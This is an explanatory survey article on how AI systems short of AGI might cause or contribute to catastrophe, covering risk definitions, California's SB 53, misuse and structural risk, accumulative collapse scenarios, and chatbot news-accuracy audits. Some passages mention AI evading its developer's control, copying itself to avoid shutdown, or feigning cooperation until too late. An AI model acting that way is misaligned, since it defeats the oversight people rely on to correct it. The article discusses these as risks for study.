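# Catastrophic harm from AI systems short of AGI

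## What counts as a catastrophe, and which AI systems are meant?

Most writing about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A smaller body of work concerns less capable AI systems, including those already in use. Researchers in this area argue that such systems could cause a catastrophe, or make one more likely, by filling public life with false or worthless information, causing accidents and helping people who intend harm. Some add that the damage could weaken a society over many years, until it collapses from a shock that a healthy society would have withstood.

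In the position paper *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesized that already documented effects of AI can make known threats to humanity more likely. They added that developments over the following decade could make those effects much worse, even if nobody built AGI. Their main contribution was a map of possible causal routes.

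Judging a claim like that requires some agreement on what its terms mean. "Catastrophe" can mean anything from fifty deaths to human extinction, and "present AI" referred to quite different systems in 2022 than it does in late 2026.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the breakdown of essential services, from which people may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

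The term "existential risk" comes from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal for the victims). A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, where an adverse outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically ...".

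This is a very high bar. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not reach it, because humanity could eventually recover, and neither does a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom also ruled out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though he added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, calls the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and objects that it relegates historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. That complaint has some force as a point about priorities. But the high bar is useful for judging what AI short of AGI could do, because it keeps an argument that something would be terrible from being mistaken for an argument that humanity would never recover.

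The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later sorted existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation intact, but locked into a terrible form). In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord described collapse as a disaster that ruins the environment so thoroughly that the survivors remain foragers forever. Collapse is the outcome that matters most for AI short of AGI. According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to count as existential. A global collapse from which people can rebuild is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

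Irreversibility is hard to apply to slow-moving harms. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys rival definitions and discusses, among other choices, whether a definition should be *ex post* or *ex ante*. An *ex post* definition depends on how things turn out, so nobody could classify a collapse with confidence until long after it happened. An *ex ante* definition can be used in advance because it depends on what people could reasonably have expected at the time, but the classification then depends on someone's probability estimates.

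Bostrom's and Ord's definitions apply however quickly a catastrophe unfolds. One of Bostrom's categories, the "whimper", is a civilisation that drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value. Some researchers expect one abrupt blow from an extremely capable system (the decisive hypothesis), while others expect many smaller disruptions to wear society down until something triggers its collapse (the accumulative hypothesis). The two groups disagree about how an existential catastrophe would happen, but they can still use the same definition of one.

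### Risk factors

According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Ord defines an existential risk factor as a situation or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one. Few things could destroy humanity's prospects on their own, but many more could be risk factors.

Ord's standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity intact. It could also push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or towards paying for new and worse ones, as happened when the Second World War produced the atomic bomb. Ord told Fitch that if one could rule out great-power war over the coming century, "perhaps one-tenth of the risk would disappear". Writing *E* for an existential catastrophe in that period, the claim is roughly:

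P(*E*, given no great-power war) ≈ 0.9 × P(*E*)

The figure is one philosopher's judgement, qualified with "perhaps". But it helps show that the weight of a risk factor depends on both how likely it is and how much it increases other risks, so a severe factor that almost never occurs would add little to the total risk. Ord applied the same reasoning to climate change, which he thought posed a greater risk indirectly, by straining international cooperation, than through its direct threat to survival.

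He also gave an example that involves AI but doesn't require any AI system to fail or be misused. If automation left little work for people to do, he suggested, governments might struggle to support their citizens, new and extreme ideologies might take hold, and societies under that pressure might handle other dangers badly.

The claim that AI is a risk factor is therefore much weaker than the claim that AI could end civilisation, since almost anything that strains a society is a risk factor to some degree. The size of AI's effect matters, as does whether it raises or lowers risk once its benefits are counted. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, and say they did not aim to work out the net effect. Their hypothesis could be entirely right about the harms even if AI made the world safer on balance.

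### The legal threshold in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report on how they manage "catastrophic risk". To make that term measurable, the law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion (text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

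The numbers are only part of the test. The model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it must contribute materially to the harm. It must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
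- evaded the control of its developer or user.

And the harm must arise "from a single incident". That phrase settles whether damage that builds up can count: under the law as enacted, it can't. Suppose that unconnected fraudsters use the same model in a thousand scams, each of which costs the victims $2 million. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, and no single incident comes anywhere near it. (The scams would probably fail the conduct test as well, since people are directing them.)

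An earlier draft of the bill was broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that draft had a higher threshold of 100 people, but it counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording could plausibly have covered a long campaign by one gang, but not the combined harm done by many unconnected people. The July draft also covered models that merely assist in a cyberattack. The enacted version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it appears to exclude hackers who use a model as a capable assistant, however much they destroy. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), records that legislators had by then narrowed the bill in a dozen or so ways to meet opponents' concerns.

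It makes sense to build a reporting law around incidents because officials can date and investigate an incident, which is hard to do with a slow decline in public trust. But a developer could comply fully with SB 53 while its products added to the kind of damage that the accumulative hypothesis describes. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of covered developers, but the law doesn't require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

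Definitions of catastrophe range from California's legal threshold of 50 people to Bostrom's end of all human prospects. Most of the harms that anyone has seriously attributed to present AI would fall in the lower part of that range or below it. Even if AI had crossed the legal threshold, that would be very weak evidence that it could cause a collapse.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Researchers also sort AI risks by cause, and by 2019 they usually divided them into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when someone fakes a voice recording to trick a victim into handing over a password. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

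Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a great deal because it focuses on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that went wrong. They gave the railway as a counter-example. On one prominent account of how the First World War began, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the trains contributed to the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

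Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of risk structural and suggested a way to recognise it. Misuse or accident describes a danger well if changing one person's behaviour would sharply reduce it, for example by making the engineer more careful or the criminal less motivated. If the danger would stay about the same, it comes from the incentives and surroundings that everyone faces. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

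Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. AI that sifts surveillance data might let one country track another's submarines and missiles. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any war that followed might involve no AI. They said it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

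Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The three labels therefore overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states explicitly. One death can be both an accident and a structural failure, so adding up the totals for each label could count some harms more than once.

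The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, provides the nearest thing to an official scheme. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds closely to misuse. Malfunctions correspond to accidents, and they include loss of control over an AI system as well as ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks are a looser match for structural ones, because they cover effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, which have little in common with the structural examples of train timetables and nuclear submarines. The California legislature's formal findings in SB 53 mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and have no third category.

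Information pollution does not fit neatly into any of these schemes. It is the build-up of false, misleading or worthless content that makes reliable information harder to find or trust. Some of it is deliberate, such as a state's campaign of fake news articles. Some is accidental, as when a chatbot invents a reference and a student who trusts it copies the reference into an essay. Much of it may be neither, because a recommender system (software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees) can promote misleading content while working as designed, and people can publish machine-written filler because it is cheap. Bengio and colleagues list AI-generated content and criminal activity under malicious use, along with influence and manipulation. That category suits the state's campaign better than the filler, which is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk because stopping any one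 publisher would change almost nothing.

It is probably better to think of pollution as a condition that misuse, accidents and ordinary commerce can all cause. If pollution makes people slower to recognise a danger or agree on a response, it meets Ord's definition of a risk factor, whatever its cause.

### Why "present AI" keeps changing

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the AI of their day: face recognition, image analysis, translation and other language processing, autonomous vehicles, robotics, game-playing and recommendation engines. They also worried about advances in generating speech, text and images. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their paper in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The paper's subject terms include social networking sites and social recommendation. It uses an earlier scheme by the researcher Seth Baum, which defines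 "near-term AI" as AI that already exists or that developers are actively building with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI is whatever lies between. A system that was mid-term in 2022 can be on sale in 2026, so the same argument about near-term AI can come to cover far more capable systems.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. At least 700 million people were using leading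 AI systems every week, although adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

These figures describe the start of 2026. Systems in use by the autumn carry out longer tasks with tools, so the half hour is best read as a minimum. Evidence in this field therefore goes out of date quickly. A study of how a recommender system affected its users in 2019 may still be sound, but it provides little evidence about an agent that can write and run software. Similarly, a reassuring test of a 2024 chatbot is only weak evidence that its successors are safe.

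Researchers and companies dispute whether any existing system already counts as AGI. Such disputes are almost inevitable because the definition's phrase "nearly all intellectual tasks" doesn't specify which tasks to include or which people to compare the machine with. Existing systems are also hard to judge because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. In early 2026, models that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which tasks they look at.

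This dispute matters less to the argument about catastrophe than one might expect, because the causal routes that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe do not depend on a system reaching any particular level of intelligence. If critics decided that a current model was already AGI, the phrase "short of AGI" would no longer fit it, but it could still do the same harm.

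## Why might AI systems short of AGI cause a catastrophe?

People who worry about AI short of AGI make three main claims, some much bolder than others:

- AI makes some other catastrophe more likely, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, or leaves people less able to cope with it.
- AI does many kinds of smaller damage, which wear a society down until it collapses.
- AI makes possible a single disastrous attack or accident.

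A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might think social media has made politics nastier, and therefore the next pandemic harder to manage, without expecting civilisation to fall. The claims also need different evidence. A thousand successful frauds using AI would show that it does steady damage, but would be poor evidence that it could help someone start an epidemic.

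### Making other catastrophes more likely

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made the most modest claim, that AI is a risk factor. They described AI's effects on the balance of power and on what people know, and traced how each could contribute to threats that researchers already worried about.

Their main concern about power was rivalry between states. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may neglect safety, cooperate less on other problems and fund weapons that select their own targets. Much of this could happen even if AI proved disappointing, because each side would act on what it believed the other might gain.

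They also looked at how governments deal with large technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021, which they compared with the world's 54th-largest national economy. This comparison overstates Alphabet's size, since revenue counts total sales and GDP counts only the value added. A dispute in Australia is better evidence of these companies' power. In February 2021 the government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. A government that has to bargain like this may find it hard to regulate the same companies when more is at stake.

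Governments in both democracies and autocracies have gained power over their citizens through face recognition, predictive policing and similar tools. By 2021, more than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen feared that such tools could help a repressive regime make itself permanent, which would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

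They began their argument about information with the business model of search engines and social media. These companies earn money from advertising, so they use AI to pick whatever keeps people looking, and content that angers people does this well. Polarised users spread falsehoods more readily, which polarises them further. Convincing fakes also create a "liar's dividend", which lets a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as a fake. They argued that these effects together weaken people's ability to make decisions collectively.

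From there they followed the effects to particular catastrophes:

- **Nuclear war.** An AI arms race between nuclear powers could turn military and make a first strike more likely. A change in how well each side can steal the other's secrets, or guard its own, could add to the danger. A large nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail across the world.
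- **Pandemics.** People who distrust their government are less likely to quarantine, wear masks or accept vaccines, as the spread of COVID-19 conspiracy theories suggested. AI might also help someone design a pathogen, though in 2022 they called this "admittedly speculative". And rival states might develop biological weapons, which the world polices very cheaply. Ord noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.
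- **Climate change.** Misinformation makes it harder for the public and politicians to agree on what to do. Training AI models also uses a lot of energy. One estimate put the emissions from training a single language model at 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or about 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing.

The 300 tonnes of emissions is tiny compared with global emissions of tens of billions of tonnes a year. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, described AI's emissions as minuscule even compared with those of the rest of the computing sector. Both assessments predate the current generation of models, so neither shows how much AI's energy use matters now. But the climate argument is mainly about AI spreading misinformation, not its energy use.

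Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew all these routes as a diagram with arrows from AI to the threats. In the diagram, rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance affects only one. They took this as a tentative sign that researchers should focus most on relations between states, but called any such deduction "speculative at best". That caution is right because they didn't measure the effects, so an arrow can stand for a strong effect or a negligible one.

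### Wearing society down

Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that damage from ordinary AI systems could itself build up into an existential catastrophe. She contrasted this accumulative hypothesis with the more familiar decisive one.

The usual illustration of the decisive hypothesis is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, to make as many paperclips as possible. Acting alone, the machine quickly kills everyone, partly because people might switch it off and partly because their bodies contain useful material.

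In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage in different places. Kasirzadeh compared this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. To explain how small disruptions might add up, she borrowed from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and described four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something fairly small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
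2. **Propagation.** The effect spreads along existing connections. A trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, for example, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. **Compounding.** The effect grows as it spreads. Other AI systems may build on a faulty output and make the error worse, or the disturbance may travel in a loop and come back larger each time.
4. **Catastrophic transition.** The system crosses a threshold, after which one more small push changes its behaviour abruptly. Kasirzadeh's image is a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

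She applied these stages to the economy, politics and the military, which all affect one another. In politics, for instance, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Society may partly recover between disruptions, but she argues that its ability to correct itself declines as the damage accumulates.

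Kasirzadeh then described a scenario to show how the process might end. She called it "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The story takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led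 bloc and a Chinese-led one, each with its own technology and financial system.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Efforts to restore order fail because years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or their governments. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to malfunction under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concluded that recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility.

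This story only partly supports a claim about the AI of 2026. Some of its background already exists. Kasirzadeh pointed to the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland, and convincing fakes are common. But the mass unemployment, the AI systems that maintain and improve themselves, and the attack on three continents are imagined. The story illustrates where present trends might lead if AI became much more capable and nobody managed the consequences.

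The attack also makes the story a poorer test of the hypothesis that a sufficiently fragile society could collapse after a modest shock. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be an enormous shock, and might be catastrophic for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the disaster comes from the years of accumulated damage and how much from the attack. A story in which a weakened society collapsed after an ordinary recession or a regional power cut would have been a better test.

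Kasirzadeh anticipated the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replied that the complexity is realistic and gives people a reason to watch for warning signs and dangerous thresholds. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. She did not try to say where the thresholds lie, so nobody can tell whether a given country is approaching one or going through a temporary decline. She proposed computer simulations as a next step. She also offered a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe that people might recover from. This version is easier to defend because nobody has to show that the damage would be permanent.

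### One disastrous attack or accident

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the scientist and author Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about chatbots, wrote that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have little to do with AGI. He was still worried about the risk from mediocre AI, which he called "MAI risk".

Marcus argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often comes from access; even a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Language models had done little harm while they were laboratory curiosities, but criminals now knew about them and companies were connecting them to the outside world. One company, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let such models operate almost any software, even though they often produced false information. Marcus thought that terrorists with AI tools, perhaps aided by mass-produced propaganda, might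 cause a nuclear war or deliberately spread a pathogen worse than COVID-19.

He was frank about how little he knew. He had suggested a figure of 1% on Twitter, but described it as a thought experiment and said only that the real likelihood was "not 0%". His point about access is good, and a reliable test of intelligence would not have shown which systems to worry about. But he left out most of the steps between a propaganda campaign and a nuclear war. His argument also implies that people can reduce the risk by restricting AI systems' access to weapons, power stations and bank accounts, because the systems get access only when people grant it or fail to keep them out.

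A fuller account came from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into four sources:

- malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm on purpose;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to use unsafe systems;
- organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from complicated technology and the organisations that build it;
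- rogue AIs, meaning the problem of controlling machines more intelligent than people.

They acknowledged that the AI of 2023 was not advanced enough to contribute to every danger on their list. The rogue AIs they described are more intelligent than people, so that category mostly falls outside the topic of AI short of AGI. The other three categories don't depend on superhuman intelligence, although some of the examples they gave do.

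For malicious use, they recalled the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. It killed 13 people that day and seriously injured 5,800. The gap between what the cult wanted and what it managed suggests that lack of skill may be an important protection, and AI could weaken it. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people already had the training and equipment to create new pathogens. They argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people:

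chance of an engineered pandemic ∝ number of people able to cause one

If AI assistants gave a hundred times as many people the skills to cause a catastrophe, the chance of one would be about a hundred times larger. This holds only if the newcomers are as likely to try and to succeed as the people who already have the skills. Someone who can get a design from a chatbot but can't do the laboratory work doesn't count toward this number.

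As an example of a destructive cyberattack, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the 2015 attack by Russian military hackers on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. The attack shows that hackers can black out part of a country, which is far less than Kasirzadeh's three continents. Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI could make such attacks faster and more frequent. It could also help attackers hide, leading the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. But they said it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

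The accident that requires the least capable AI is a "flash war". If several countries let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm could set off a spiral of attacks before anyone had time to intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and turned ordinary price movements into a trillion-dollar loss within minutes. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a flash war would be irreversible. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, but an automated system might have launched a counterattack.

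Richards and colleagues are sceptical about most talk of AI-caused extinction, but they take the danger of autonomous nuclear weapons seriously. They wrote that an accident with such weapons is more likely to involve a flawed, fairly unintelligent system than a superintelligent one, and pointed out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* runs on a program stored on tape. Governments could have built such a machine decades ago, so AI may mainly make the idea more tempting. As AI becomes better at analysing a battlefield and the pace of fighting increases, commanders may feel that they don't have time to wait for a human decision. The danger therefore depends more on what governments choose to automate than on how intelligent the AI is.

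The idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human level is also central to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

### The argument in five premises

The case for catastrophe through accumulated damage has five premises:

1. Present AI systems do real harm in several areas of life.
2. The harm outlasts the event that caused it and weakens the response to the next one.
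3. The affected systems depend on one another, so damage spreads between them.
4. Sooner or later, a trigger will come.
5. Recovery is not assured.

The other two claims can do without some of these.

| Premise | AI makes other catastrophes likelier | AI wears society down | One attack or accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real harm now | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 2. Lasting weakness | Needed only if AI works by weakening the response | Needed | Not needed |
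| 3. Linked systems | Not needed | Needed | Needed only if the damage has to spread |
| 4. A trigger | Some other danger must exist | Needed | The attack or accident is the trigger |
| 5. Recovery not assured | Needed only for an existential catastrophe | Needed only for an existential catastrophe | Needed only for an existential catastrophe |

The claim about a single attack or accident also depends on a premise that isn't on the list, which is that an AI system can give an attacker enough help, or has enough access itself, for one event to kill or ruin people on a huge scale. A society that functions well and has no history of harm from AI could still suffer such an event, so evidence about misinformation or job losses is almost irrelevant to this claim. Tests of what AI systems can do and records of what people have connected them to are much more useful.

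The claim about wearing society down needs the most to go wrong. Suppose someone finds each of the five premises quite plausible and gives it an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So even a sympathetic reader might think the complete argument probably fails. With only the first four premises, which are enough for a catastrophe that people can recover from, the figure is about 0.41. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are matters of degree, since harm can last for a month or for a generation.

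Few people dispute the first premise, and the fourth is almost as safe because wars, epidemics and financial crises recur throughout history. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns the second, third and fifth. Societies push back against harm, and people who regard AI as a normal technology expect institutions to adapt to it as they did to earlier inventions. Some object that people have recovered from past collapses, and Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Tight connections help damage spread, but they also help food, money and repair crews reach the places that need them, so it isn't obvious that they make recovery harder overall.

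### Why many researchers worry more about AGI

According to Kasirzadeh, most writing about existential risk from AI has assumed the decisive hypothesis. Ord, for example, wrote in 2020 that he uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in a 2023 interview that he did not think the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, were as "existentially serious" as his own.

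There is a good reason for this view. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that an oil spill is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI system with goals of its own might, for example by copying itself in case people shut it down, or by pretending to cooperate until it was too late to stop it. With fraud or disinformation, criminals adapt when police close off one method, but no single mind is working to prevent society as a whole from recovering. A superintelligent opponent would explain why centuries of repair work might fail, but anyone who thinks that present AI could cause an unrecoverable collapse has to explain why that work would fail with nobody organising against it.

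Ord's phrase, on the other hand, does little to settle the question. A slow decline could also have a decisive moment, the last point at which recovery was possible, and people might not notice it at the time. Ord has described climate change as the combined result of many people's small choices. Whether a catastrophe has one decisive moment depends partly on how one describes it, and is a separate question from whether AI short of AGI could cause it.

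Experts also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, includes selected answers to a question about the biggest misconception in this area. One respondent named the idea that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating harms to society. Another objected that the current approach to AI does not lead to general AI. A few selected answers can't show how common these opinions are.

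People can doubt that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe without accepting the accumulative hypothesis. Richards and colleagues, for example, consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before it could do without people, and people could intervene at each step. But they also wrote that a breakdown of democracy or of the social fabric would be bad but might not be existential.

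Some slow routes to disaster also require more capable AI than exists today. In a scenario described by Hendrycks and colleagues, companies replace whole departments with AI to keep up with their competitors. Business then moves too fast for people to follow, so they hand over more decisions and eventually lose the skills they would need to take back control. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called this kind of process "gradual disempowerment". It is slow, like Kasirzadeh's process, but it needs no trigger or collapse. The economy could run smoothly while people lost their influence over it. But AI would first have to be able to do most of the work for which companies and governments now depend on people.

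### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

This disagreement has turned into an argument about priorities. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argued in more detail that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers have limited time and money, so making extinction a global priority would take attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. Some rules could also work against each other. Restricting the open release of AI models might make a runaway system less likely, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

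They compared the argument for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero outweighs every ordinary harm. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons this way, but it has less force against someone who thinks the probability is substantial.

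*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of the distraction argument. The experiments were preregistered, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The catastrophe headlines increased their concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms.

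This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they read about. But Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with laws, research funding and regulators' time, and people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view, a possibility that an experiment with headlines can't test.

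Marcus thought it was a mistake to treat present harms and greater dangers as competing concerns. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warned that ignoring present harms gets people used to them, which makes it easier to drift into greater dangers.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the two camps have more in common than they think, because reducing fraud, surveillance and disinformation now would also reduce the chance of a collapse later. She recommends international monitoring and strict central control for the most advanced AI, much as governments try to control nuclear weapons. She recommends a different approach for accumulating harms, a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. The two camps would still compete for some of the same money, because a government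 with a limited budget would have to decide how much to spend on each approach.

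## How far does AI-generated content mislead the public?

Some writers on AI risk fear that false content could leave a society unable to make decisions together. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list this among the catastrophic risks of AI and rank it below the existential risks. In their account, disinformation campaigns might break up people's shared picture of reality until democratic institutions fail.

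Voters in every democracy believe some things that are untrue. Their mistakes distort a collective decision only if many people make them and the mistakes lean the same way, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. AI could contribute to this in four ways:

- a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody intended, and the user believes it;
- someone uses AI to write or deliver propaganda;
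- cheap machine-made text and images bury reliable information, whether or not they are false;
- people who know that fakes are common stop believing genuine evidence, which is the "liar's dividend".

### Wrong answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits of how AI assistants handle news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports the results. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was poor sourcing (31% of answers), such as citing a page that didn't support the assistant's claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers.

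The 45% figure is the share of answers with significant problems, not the share that were false. Google's Gemini raised it considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined. The journalists who marked the answers weren't neutral, since the assistants compete with their employers for readers. Nobody marked human-written summaries by the same standard, so the audit can't show how much worse the assistants were.

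The assistants did worst on stories that were still changing, which are often the ones where people most need accurate news. Excluding problems with sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

They were also improving. The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's part of the audit was 37%, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run a few months earlier. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so the best-known figures in this field describe products more than a year old.

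NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asks leading chatbots about false stories in the news and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate above 28% in January 2026.

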